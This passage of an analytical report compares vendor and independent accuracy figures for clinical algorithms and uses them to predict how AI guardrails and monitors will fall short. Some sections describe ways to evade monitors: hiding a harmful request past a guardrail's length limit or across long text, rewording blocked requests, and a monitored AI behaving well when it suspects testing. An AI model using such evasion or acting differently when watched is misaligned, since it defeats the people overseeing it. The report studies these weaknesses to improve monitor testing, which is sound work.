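Some variation between hospitals is inevitable, because each study covers a limited number of patients and luck affects its result. A statistic called I² estimates the share of the variation that luck does not explain. Researchers first calculate Q, which adds up the squared distances of the results from their average and gives more weight to the more precise ones. If luck were the only cause of variation, Q would be close to the number of results, k, minus one. The formula is:

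I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

For the deterioration model, k is 15 and I² is 97.2%, so the formula gives a Q of about 500, compared with the 14 expected from chance alone. I² was at least 93% for all five models with more than one study, so nearly all the variation reflects real differences in patients, hospitals or research methods.

Even small differences can produce a high I² when studies are very large, because chance then has little effect on the results. The no-show model's two results are only 0.07 apart, but its I² is 98.6%, higher than the 93.6% for the readmission model, whose seven results span 0.25.

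The range of results is more useful to a buyer than the average. For Epic's deterioration and readmission models, scores varied more between hospitals than the independent average differed from Epic's figure. The deterioration model's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health system, although its independent average was only 0.01 below Epic's figure. The readmission model scored between 0.72 and 0.76 at three Duke University hospitals, a spread slightly larger than its average shortfall from Epic's figure.

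The average is therefore a weak forecast for any one hospital, even when its confidence interval is narrow. For the deterioration model, Patel and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.80 for the average across hospitals. Eight of the 15 individual results fall outside that interval.

### Selection of patients and studies

Some studies covered patients unlike those a hospital would normally use the model for. The lowest readmission result, 0.51, came from 467 outpatients receiving antibiotics by drip or injection. Another study covered only cancer patients, and a third took place in Switzerland. The remaining four results, all from general inpatients at US hospitals, average 0.73, the same as Epic's figure. The readmission model's small shortfall may therefore come entirely from the choice of patients.

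The same check reduces the end-of-life model's shortfall but does not remove it. Two of the model's three studies covered only people with cancer, and one of those tested predictions of death within six months instead of a year. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or older and found an AUROC of 0.82, which is still 0.07 below Epic's figure. The no-show model's shortfall grows under this check, because its AUROC was 0.58 in the broader study of 92,457 primary care patients and 0.65 in the study of 1,406 people with HIV.

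Publication bias could push the averages either way. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, which would make the models look better than they are. The bias could also make them look worse, because a hospital has little reason to write a paper about a product that works as advertised, whereas the failure of a widely used product is newsworthy.

Researchers may also have an interest in the result. At least five of the seven deterioration studies came from teams presenting their own models, which had to beat Epic's. If this biased their results, it probably made Epic's model look worse, so the close match with Epic's figure is more convincing.

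This record suggests that an Epic model nobody outside the company has tested could well fall short of the vendor's figure by 0.1 or more, and is unlikely to score well above it. Six models from one company are too few for a more exact forecast. Hospitals also used these six widely enough for researchers to study them, and less popular models could be worse.

### Six deterioration scores on the same patients

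When two products have different AUROCs at different hospitals, the cause may be the product or the patients. Head-to-head tests separate these causes by testing the products on the same patients. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six deterioration scores on 362,926 stays at the seven Yale New Haven hospitals. Three were commercial: Epic's model, the Rothman Index and AgileMD's eCART. The others, MEWS, NEWS and NEWS2, were simple public scores that add up points for abnormal vital signs.

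The AUROCs below are for predicting death on a ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. For the alert figures, the researchers set each score's threshold to roughly match the sensitivity of a NEWS score of 5 for individual readings.

| Score | AUROC, all hospitals | Lowest and highest hospital | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 0.866–0.931 | 20% | 84% |
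| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 0.780–0.874 | 30% | 82% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 0.784–0.870 | 32% | 84% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 0.746–0.881 | 21% | 71% |
| Epic | 0.808 | 0.727–0.856 | 33% | 82% |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 0.720–0.806 | 36% | 83% |

A free alternative may work better than a vendor's model even when the vendor's figure is accurate. Epic's model matched its vendor figure in this test but came fifth of six. NEWS, which a nurse can work out on paper, had a higher AUROC and caught slightly more deteriorations with slightly fewer alerts. At a stricter threshold, counting missed deteriorations as zero hours, the median warning was at most 1 hour for Epic's model, 8 hours for NEWS and 11 for eCART.

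In this test, all six scores did best at the same hospital, which had the lowest rate of transfers to intensive care. Five of the six did worst at another, which had the oldest patients and the highest death rate. A poor local result may therefore mean that the hospital's patients are hard to assess, in which case switching products would help only partly.

This was not an independent validation of eCART. The researchers list AgileMD among their affiliations, and four of them helped develop eCART (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*). They also calculated eCART and the public scores afterwards from stored records, while Epic's model and the Rothman Index had run live. eCART's lead is large and appeared at all seven hospitals, but a buyer would want people with no stake in the product to confirm it.

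NEWS's advantage over Epic's model is less certain. Edelson and colleagues note that Epic's model appeared to do better than NEWS in earlier studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University. The Vanderbilt team counted calls to the hospital's emergency response team as deteriorations, and staff who could see Epic's score may have made some of those calls because of it.

### Software that screens for diabetic eye disease

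Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness if untreated. Screening programmes photograph patients' eyes, and trained graders decide who needs to see a specialist. Many companies sell software to do some of this work, so it is one of the few medical tasks where researchers have compared many proprietary products.

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms from five companies, out of 23 invited, on photographs from 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. All seven algorithms had regulatory approval or were in clinical use somewhere. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and the false-positive rate from 16% to 40%.

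Those figures partly reflect an unusual definition of who should be referred. The algorithms were supposed to refer anyone with retinopathy, however mild, and anyone whose photographs were unreadable. Nearly half of the cases they should have referred had unreadable photographs. In Seattle, where staff did not routinely dilate patients' pupils, graders could not read the photographs from 16% of visits, compared with 2% in Atlanta. An algorithm could therefore lose a lot of sensitivity by grading photographs that a human grader would have rejected.

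The results for serious disease do not have this problem. Specialists regraded the photographs from 735 visits, and the researchers used only the readable photographs to test for more advanced retinopathy. Three of the seven algorithms detected moderate or worse disease about as sensitively as the veterans' usual graders. One algorithm missed 26% of cases at the most advanced stage, where the usual graders missed none.

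Nobody outside the study can tell which product that was. Lee and colleagues name the five companies but label the algorithms A to G, because they had promised anonymity to encourage companies to take part. Readers also can't compare the results with each company's own figures. The study is good evidence that products on the market differ widely, but a hospital could not use it to avoid the worst one.

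Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) named the products they tested in a later study in England, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. They invited 25 companies, and eight took part. They ran the products on photographs from about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London and compared the results with the final human grades. In the proposed use, the software would clear healthy patients and send everyone else's photographs to a human grader.

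| Product | Sensitivity, all disease needing referral | Sensitivity, most advanced stage | False-positive rate | Visits still needing a human grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 97.5% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
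| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

All eight products did at least as well as the programme's first-line human graders on moderate-to-severe and advanced disease, a much better result than in the US study. They differed mainly in how they balanced missed mild cases against false alarms. NEC's software missed very little but would have left almost three-quarters of visits for human graders, while MONA's would have left less than a quarter. Some products were better than others on both counts. For example, EyeArt detected more disease than Eyecheckup AI and raised fewer false alarms.

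The sensitivities in the table leave out unreadable photographs. When Rudnicka and colleagues counted them as cases to refer, MONA's sensitivity fell from 84% to 75% and NEC's from 99% to 96%.

The two studies used different patients and target definitions, so the better results in London do not prove that the software improved. Eyenuk, Retmarker and the makers of OphtAI took part in both, and comparing their results could have helped to settle the question, but the US study did not identify which results were theirs. Other evidence is closer to the London results. *From validation to public health impact* (2026) describes a review of 34 real-world studies with a pooled sensitivity of 94% and a false-positive rate of 11%, again only for readable photographs.

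In both tests, most of the invited companies did not take part. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some may have feared poor results, and that those who accepted may have developed their products on patients similar to those in the test. An untested product is therefore probably no better than the average tested product and could well be worse. Naming the products did not obviously deter companies, since about a third accepted in London, where products were named, compared with about a fifth in the anonymous US study.

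### Lung, chest and breast imaging

A comparison of lung products shows how the choice of cases can change every AUROC in a test without changing the ranking. *Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment* (Tokur, von Stackelberg and colleagues, 2026) tested named products on the scans of 374 patients in Heidelberg who had a small lung growth, or nodule. Two of them assessed whether the nodule was likely to be cancer. Optellum's Virtual Nodule Clinic had an AUROC of 0.89 and Coreline's Aview LCS had 0.77, about the same as the 0.76 for radiologists' reports.

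In 145 of the patients, the nodule was counted as harmless because it had not grown suspiciously in at least two years. When Tokur and colleagues excluded those patients, leaving only nodules that a laboratory had examined, the AUROCs fell to 0.74 for Optellum and 0.59 for Coreline. Doctors usually take a sample only when a nodule worries them, so the remaining harmless nodules were probably the ones that looked most like cancer. A vendor could accurately report either the original AUROCs or the lower ones.

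The comparison favoured Optellum in two ways. The researchers excluded types of nodule that its software does not accept, and Coreline's product sorts nodules into categories for follow-up care instead of estimating the risk of cancer. The result is useful for choosing between these two products for this purpose, but it gives little idea of how a third product would perform.

Sometimes neither product is better overall. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (2026) compares two commercial products, again labelled A and B, on 1,707 chest X-rays. Product A was more sensitive for fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, while product B raised fewer false alarms for all three. The main sensitivity figures exclude 45% of the abnormalities found on CT, because radiologists could not see them on the X-ray. This is a fair test of software that reads X-rays, but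 a patient might take "sensitivity" to mean the share of all abnormalities that the software finds.

A clinical algorithm's performance can depend as much on the equipment as on the patients. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) reports that one breast-screening product did about as well as the usual two human readers on images from Siemens and GE machines. It did considerably worse on images from Philips machines, even after the researchers set a separate threshold for each make. A hospital that buys new scanners may therefore need to repeat its local validation, even if its patients and software stay the same.

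### How many products have published evidence

Most products have never been tested this way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,614 authorisations of AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Estimates of the share with published evidence vary widely, largely because researchers count different things.

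*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest estimate. Of the 1,357 devices with FDA authorisation by December 2025, it links 34 to a registered clinical trial, 12 to a peer-reviewed paper and three to a study of outcomes such as death or readmission. It counts only papers that report a registered trial. Most accuracy studies use old records and are not registered as trials, so 12 is far too low as a count of devices with any published evidence. The figure of three is more informative, because a company that wanted to prove a benefit to patients would normally register a trial.

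In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) searched by product and company name for papers on 173 radiology products with the CE mark, which allows sale in the European Union. By March 2023, 66% had at least one peer-reviewed paper, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. For 31% of the 173 products, at least one paper went beyond accuracy to cover doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs.

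Only 45% of the newer papers were independent of the vendor, a slightly smaller share than in the 2020 review. Antonissen and colleagues do not report how many products had an independent paper, but the share is at most 66% and probably well below that. Even an independent paper may test only whether the software works technically.

Official documents supply little of the missing information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices. Only 53% of the summaries described a study's design, 47% gave the number of patients or samples, and six devices had a randomised trial.

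These counts measure how much buyers can check, and a product without a paper may still work well. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.80 for its deterioration model and 0.77 for its no-show model, so the two looked equally credible to a buyer before outsiders tested them. In those tests, the deterioration model's AUROC stayed close to Epic's figure on average, while the no-show model's fell to about 0.62.

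## Why measured accuracy falls, and what this predicts for AI monitors

An independent team can measure lower accuracy than a vendor even if the vendor measured honestly and the tool has not changed. The hospital studies point to several causes, and each has a counterpart in AI monitors. Closed products face the same problems, but most of the monitors below are guardrails that anyone can download, because their makers publish more detail than the sellers of closed services do.

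### Different target definitions

Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about which patients had sepsis, but even an agreed definition may not match what doctors need. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition Epic adopted for version 2. A model that accurately predicts Sepsis-3 four hours ahead could therefore still warn doctors three hours after these clinicians would have started treatment.

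An AI monitor's target definition is usually a content policy, and policies can differ enormously. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label 62 pairs of images under five policies. The share labeled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. Both extremes were deliberately unusual, so real customers' policies would differ less. But guardrails trained under a single policy did much worse under policies they weren't trained on, and any customer whose rules differ from the vendor's would be using a guardrail under such a policy.

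*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested two of Meta's models on applying the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard, the guardrail, often missed insults and nudity that the policy explicitly covers, while Llama 4, a general-purpose model from the same family, followed the policy. Llama Guard presumably applied a narrower definition of harm that it had learned in training.

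Qwen3Guard, a guardrail from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a setting for such differences. It sorts text into safe, unsafe and controversial, and the customer decides whether controversial text counts as harmful (strict mode) or not (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives its results as F1 scores. F1 combines sensitivity and PPV into one number, 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV), here on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the scores of the largest version on English prompts:

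| Mode | ToxicChat benchmark | Aegis benchmark | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 68.9 | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| Loose | 82.8 | 76.0 | 86.3 |
| Better mode for each benchmark | 82.8 | 91.4 | 90.0 |

The Qwen team's headline average of 90.0 is correct, but neither mode reaches it alone. A note under the team's table explains that the average uses the better mode for each benchmark. Another guardrail, PolyGuard-Qwen, averaged 87.0, so Qwen3Guard beats it only by switching modes between benchmarks. A customer can pick the mode that suits its policy, but it needs its own labelled examples to find out which one that is. When the company Astroware compared its guardrail with Qwen3Guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), it used Qwen3Guard's strict average of 86.2, which is also correct.

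Astroware also reviewed 1,420 of its own guardrail's apparent errors and concluded that most of the prompts it had missed were harmless and had been wrongly labeled harmful. The reviewers applied Astroware's policy, so the result may show only that this policy differs from the ones behind the benchmarks. They also checked only apparent errors, so wrong labels that agreed with the guardrail went uncorrected, and the review could only raise the guardrail's score.

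Guardrails also differ in what they classify as harmful. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and a third guardrail often gave different verdicts on the same request or reply. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a guardrail for Polish, mentions an earlier comparison that scored each product against its own list of harms. In a test like that, every product can score well even if they all define harm differently.

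### Easier and harder cases

A tool's AUROC depends on how much the positive and negative cases differ. In Tuttle and colleagues' study of version 2 of the sepsis model, the AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69, though both groups went to the same three hospitals. Older patients more often have other illnesses that look like sepsis, which probably explains much of the difference. A vendor that happened to test on younger patients would get a higher AUROC without doing anything wrong.

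Guardrail scores vary even more between benchmarks. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 98.0 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful requests, and 51.3 on ToxicChat, where abusive and harmless messages are hard to tell apart. Part of that gap may come from different shares of harmful prompts in the two sets, since F1 includes PPV, which depends on prevalence. A vendor that chooses its own benchmarks could still truthfully advertise either number.

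Many vendors use language models to write their test prompts. Astroware warns that such prompts tend to be cleaner and more uniform than what real users type, which inflates accuracy. Public benchmarks may be too easy for a similar reason. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the guardrail that did best on public prompts did far worse on prompts the researchers wrote themselves.

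Harmful replies are even harder to collect, because AI models with safety training rarely produce them. The Qwen team used models without that training to write the unsafe replies for its training data. Those replies may be more blatant than the occasional harmful reply from a customer's safety-trained chatbot, which the guardrail would have to catch.

### Leakage and familiar test cases

Version 1 of the sepsis model appeared much more accurate when the evaluation included scores from after the first treatment orders. An AI monitor can pick up a similar hint if it scores a conversation after the chatbot has replied, because a refusal indicates that the chatbot has already classified the request as harmful. A monitor that treats refusals as a sign of harm will do well on a test set full of them, even though the chatbot had already prevented the harm in those conversations. Testers could check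 for this as Kamran and colleagues did, by evaluating the monitor only on text from before the refusal. They could also test it separately on conversations in which the chatbot complied.

A tool's accuracy can also be overstated because its maker trained it on the test cases. The hospital studies mostly avoided this problem, because patient records are private and new patients arrive every day. Benchmark prompts are public, so a maker may train on them without noticing. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, which detects attempts to manipulate an AI through its input, had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data. On 200 new examples its F1 was zero, because it caught none of the harmful ones. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation. But the new examples appear to be requests for harmful content, which protectai-v2 may not have been designed to flag, so some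 of the drop may come from a different definition of the target.

### Thresholds that do not carry over

Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of version 2. At that threshold in Tuttle and colleagues' study, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and 67% in patients over 69. It also flagged 0.8% of the younger patients without sepsis and 32% of the older ones. A hospital with mostly elderly patients would therefore get far more alarms at this threshold than one with mostly young patients.

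Retraining the model on local data does not remove the problem. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had retrained the model, and the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases still ranged from 14 to 37. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends retraining on at least 35,000 encounters, and few buyers of an AI monitor are likely to have that many labelled transcripts.

A guardrail's scores depend on what users talk about. Harmless messages on a gaming platform often mention killing, so they will tend to score higher for violence than harmless messages to a bank. The same threshold would then give the two companies very different false-positive rates.

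The maker's training data also affects the scores. The Qwen team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples in training made its model pass some borderline text it had previously classified as unsafe. An update to a closed monitor could therefore change the number of alarms even if the customer keeps the same threshold.

### Scoring patients or predictions, conversations or messages

Tuttle and colleagues scored the same sepsis data per patient and per prediction. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction. Staff would have faced about 6 false alerts for each correct one under per-patient scoring and 24 under per-prediction scoring.

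The per-patient method favoured the model in two ways. For patients with sepsis, it counted only scores from the last eight hours before onset. If a patient triggered an alert on Monday and developed sepsis on Thursday, the method left out Monday's alert, although staff would have had to respond to it. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger a false alarm, because their median stay was only 4.7 hours. The per-prediction method repeats the test every hour, comparing patients who are still in hospital at the same point and are probably more alike.

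The bias can also go the other way, as it probably did in Kamran and colleagues' data, where patients without sepsis had much longer to produce a high score.

The drop of 0.24 that Tuttle and colleagues found is also unusually large. When Wong and colleagues scored individual predictions over a four-hour window, the AUROC fell by only 0.03 to 0.07 at their four sites. They did not average separate results for each hour, and their hospitals had retrained the model. The unit of scoring affects measured accuracy, but how much depends on the method.

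Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge that neither unit is always the right one. A nurse who has to respond to every alert needs the figure per prediction. A hospital that uses the first alert to put a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay can use the figure per patient. Accuracy for AI monitors can similarly be measured per message, per conversation or per account. A guardrail that blocks single messages needs a low false-positive rate per message, while a team that investigates suspicious accounts needs to know how many innocent users it will investigate.

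Long inputs can raise a monitor's false-positive rate. HaloGuard can split a long text into overlapping windows and flag the whole text if any window looks harmful. In Astroware's example, a text of 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) needs about four windows of 4,096 tokens. The smaller HaloGuard model had a false-positive rate of 4.3% on benchmarks. If that rate applied to each window and the errors were independent, a harmless text of this length would have a 16% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.957⁴ ≈ 0.16). With windows of 1,200 tokens, the longest input used in training, the text would need about 16 windows, and the chance would be about 50%. Because the windows overlap, their errors are not independent and the true rates would be lower, but they could still be well above 4.3%.

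A customer may also need a verdict before the text is complete. Chatbots usually display a reply as they generate it, so a guardrail that waits for the end cannot stop the user from reading the beginning. The Qwen team built a version of its guardrail that checks each token as it appears, and found it somewhat less accurate than the version that reads whole replies.

### Excluded cases

Tuttle and colleagues excluded 119 hospital stays in which sepsis began at the time of the first score. If those stays were counted as missed cases, the model's sensitivity would fall from 62% to 56%. Excluding them makes sense in a study of prediction, but a hospital still has to treat those patients, without any warning from the model.

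For guardrails, the most obvious omission is long text. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that most guardrails can process only 1,024 or 2,048 tokens at once, which is a few pages at most. A customer can learn little from accuracy on short prompts about how a guardrail handles long documents or conversations. The customer can learn nothing from it about how the guardrail handles users who exploit the limit by putting a harmful request beyond it, after pages of harmless text.

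Test designers can also lose the hard cases during labelling. *SafeAtlas-VL* sorts requests and replies into five levels, and the clearly safe and clearly unsafe levels contain only examples on which all three guardrails agreed. Keeping the disputed examples in separate levels is good practice, but a vendor that reported accuracy only on the two clear levels would be testing its product on cases that were easy for other guardrails.

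### Drift, and alarms that change the outcome

A tool that was accurate when its buyer tested it may not stay accurate. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a risk model used across the US Veterans Health Administration. It treated the start of the pandemic as a separate period of sudden change. The review *From model failure to system harm* cites a study of kidney injury prediction in which drift was uneven and updating the model improved its performance.

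The system an AI monitor watches can change in a day, when its developer releases a new model. The new model may phrase its replies differently or use new tools. Activation monitors are especially vulnerable to such changes, because they read a model's internal states and a new model may represent the same idea differently.

Alarms can also affect the outcome that researchers use to judge them. If a doctor treats a patient because of an alert and the patient never develops sepsis, a useful warning counts as a false alarm. Version 2 of the sepsis model could instead look more accurate than it is, because an alert may prompt the tests and antibiotics that make a patient count as a case. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends trials in which researchers randomly assign hospital units to work with or without the model.

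A guardrail changes users' behaviour more directly. Suppose it blocks a harmful request and the user rewords it until the sixth version gets through. The guardrail caught five of six harmful messages, a sensitivity of 83%, but its sensitivity is zero when scored by conversation, because the user still got what they wanted.

Training can produce the same effect more slowly. The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard to grade another model's replies during training, and the model became safer. But the unsafe replies that remain after such training will tend to be those Qwen3Guard misses, so its sensitivity is likely to be lower on that model than on a benchmark.

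### How far the comparison with medicine holds

AI monitors could do worse than the clinical record suggests because some users work hard to get past them, whereas patients do not try to hide sepsis from a prediction model. For example, a user can spread a harmful request across a long text so that each part looks innocent. A vendor can test only against tricks it knows about, so accuracy will tend to fall as users discover new ones.

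The monitored AI may also recognise that it is being tested. If it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the testers will see little misbehaviour, and what they do see may be unusually careless. A monitor that catches those cases could still miss more careful misbehaviour.

The worst events are also too rare for a company to measure reliably how often its monitor catches them. Wong and colleagues had 7,401 encounters with sepsis. Suppose one transcript in ten million contains a serious attempt to build a weapon, and a company manages to find all ten such transcripts among 100 million. Even if the monitor had flagged all ten, its true sensitivity could be as low as 74%, because a monitor with that sensitivity would catch all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

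Independent researchers also have less time to study AI systems. The first independent validation of version 1 of the sepsis model came out three years after Epic released it, when hospitals were still using the same formula. AI developers release new models much more often, so a study that took as long might describe a system nobody uses any more.

In other ways, AI monitors are easier to test. Researchers cannot produce the same patient with and without sepsis, but they can produce nearly the same text or image with and without the harmful content. Piao and colleagues used an image editor to replace only the harmful part of a picture, such as by turning a weapon into a camera. If a guardrail flags both versions, it is reacting to something other than the weapon.

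Outsiders can also test many monitors without private records. Tuttle and colleagues could not share their patient data because of ethics rules, so nobody else can rerun their analysis. By contrast, Kang and colleagues sent their own test cases to Microsoft's and Amazon's services. *Baszta* ran several rival guardrails on the same public data and reported that its own guardrail came first on only one of four benchmarks. Outsiders cannot test the monitors that AI companies run internally in this way, because they cannot query them.

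The clinical record is probably a reasonable guide to how guardrails handle ordinary harmful content, and testers can check this with little effort. Monitors will probably do worse than the clinical record suggests at catching determined attackers or an AI that conceals what it is doing.

### Five predictions

If AI monitors resemble clinical algorithms, independent tests of them should show five things. Much of the evidence is already public, so these are not forecasts of unknown results, but each could turn out to be wrong.

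1. Vendor figures will exceed independent ones on average, but not for every product. Three of six Epic models came within 0.03 of Epic's figure, and the other three fell short by at least 0.11. Other medical models show a similar pattern. TREWS, a rival sepsis tool, had an AUROC of 0.97 on internal data and 0.88 in live use at five hospitals, according to Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming sepsis management*. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* lists seven studies with both internal and external results. The external results were equal or lower in five of them, higher in one, and mixed in the other. It would count against the prediction if independent results matched or beat the vendor's figure for most monitors. If every monitor fell far short, the second half of the prediction would be wrong. Claims of "up to" a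 certain accuracy are a poor test, because they describe the best case and an average will almost always be lower.

2. Performance will vary more between deployments than the average shortfall. This is the least certain of the five, because the clinical evidence is mixed. It clearly holds for Epic's deterioration and readmission models, and more or less for version 1 of the sepsis model. The end-of-life and no-show models fell short by more than the distance between their best and worst results, though each had only two or three studies. A monitor that gave similar results for several customers with different users and languages, all well below the vendor's figure, would count against it.

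3. Vendor thresholds will not carry over. At the same threshold, Epic's end-of-life model flagged 2% of the people who survived in one study and 30% in another. The prediction would fail if a monitor's default setting gave roughly the same sensitivity and false-positive rate wherever customers used it. False-positive rates within a factor of two of each other would be a fair standard. Testing this requires access to several customers' traffic, since a single public benchmark has only one mix of cases.

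4. False alarms will limit the use of monitors even where AUROC holds up. Version 2 of the sepsis model matched Epic's AUROC, and at least 74% of its alarms were still false at every site. In live use, about 73% of alarms from TREWS were false. Serious misuse of AI is probably much rarer than sepsis, so this prediction follows largely from arithmetic. It would be wrong if harmful cases turned out to be common, or if vendors got false-positive rates down to about one in 10,000. It would also be wrong if a cheap second check removed most false alarms without losing many true ones, because the first monitor's false alarms would then cost little.

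5. Vendors and buyers will define the target differently. The Bluesky example already supports this, so it is more useful to ask how much of any shortfall the definitions explain. A buyer could find out by labelling one sample of its own traffic twice, first under the vendor's policy and then under its own. If the monitor matches the vendor's figure on the first set of labels and does much worse on the second, the definition is the main problem. Nearly identical labels would count against the prediction. If the labels differ but the monitor does badly on both sets, the definitions do not explain the shortfall, and changing the policy settings is unlikely to fix it.

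## Independent tests of commercial moderation, guardrail and AI-text detection services

Outsiders can test a closed moderation service without its vendor's help by sending it texts that people have already labelled and counting the mistakes. Finding out whether the vendor overstated the service's accuracy is harder because it also requires a vendor figure for the same task, and there was none for most of the services below.

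### Five moderation services and hate speech

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five services that score text for abuse: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, and Perspective API from Jigsaw, a sister company of Google. (The Amazon and Microsoft services are separate products from Bedrock Guardrails and Azure AI Content Safety.) The audit sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, and its main tests, run twice about three months apart, gave consistent results. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024) had already tested all of these services except Perspective.

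The researchers used four public datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments by real people, and HateXplain contains short posts, many of them openly abusive. The other two, SBIC and ToxiGen, focus on hate speech without slurs. SBIC consists of real posts that rely on stereotypes, while a language model wrote much of ToxiGen. The researchers kept only texts whose labels the annotators agreed on. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many borderline cases, so the services would probably make more mistakes on ordinary posts.

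The services differed in what they claimed to detect. Google returned scores for 16 categories, including politics and religion. Microsoft returned scores for four, of which the closest to hate speech was "offensive". For each dataset, the researchers chose the categories that best fitted its labels and used the highest score among them.

Each cell below gives the share of harmless texts that the service wrongly flagged, followed by the share of hateful texts that it missed.

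| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

OpenAI's result on ToxiGen is doubtful. The paper also gives the service's accuracy as 70%, which, with a false-positive rate of 6%, would mean it missed about 54% of the hateful texts, not 33%.

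No service was best on every dataset. Amazon made few mistakes on Civil Comments but missed half of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen. Google missed little on Civil Comments and HateXplain, mainly because it flagged most of the text in both datasets. A customer who saw only one column of the table could easily choose the wrong product.

Accuracy also depended on whom a text was about. Google flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 sentences about Jewish people, but only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 harmless ones. To compare groups without fixing a threshold, the researchers calculated an AUROC for each group on an equal mix of texts about that group and texts from the whole dataset. On ToxiGen, Microsoft's ranged from 0.49 for LGBTQIA+ people, which is no better than chance, to 0.71 for women. OpenAI's ranged from 0.82 to 0.93. The services generally flagged too many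 texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people and missed too many hateful texts about disabled, Asian and Latin American people.

This is partly because the services treat the name of a group as a sign of hate. The researchers tested this by changing one word in otherwise identical sentences, such as "straight" to "gay". On average, the word "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. These swaps affected OpenAI's service the least.

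Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the mistakes and recorded a likely reason for each. Many false alarms were neutral statements that mentioned a group, or descriptions of hateful events. For most services, the most common reason for a miss was that the text only implied the hate. Depending on the service, the two readers judged that the dataset had mislabeled 2% to 13% of the false alarms, which were hateful, and 7% to 12% of the misses, which were not. They were unsure about another 9% to 18%. Wrong labels therefore explain some of the measured errors, but probably well under half.

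### Guardrails and written policies

Kang and colleagues built a guardrail test that covers more than hate speech. They extracted over 1,000 specific rules from more than 150 official documents, including the rules of social networks, employers' codes of conduct and the EU AI Act. For each rule, a language model with little or no safety training wrote examples that broke it. The model then changed each example as little as possible to make it harmless, so that a guardrail could not do well just by reacting to alarming words.

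The table gives the sensitivity of three closed services and, for comparison, the smaller version of Granite Guardian, an IBM guardrail that anyone can download. Where Kang and colleagues split a domain into parts, the table shows only one.

| Domain | Microsoft | Amazon | OpenAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media (messaging) | 13% | 28% | 15% | 82% |
| Human resources (service companies) | 3% | 43% | 6% | 89% |
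| Finance | 0% | 53% | 9% | 86% |
| Law | 0.3% | 33% | 5% | 74% |
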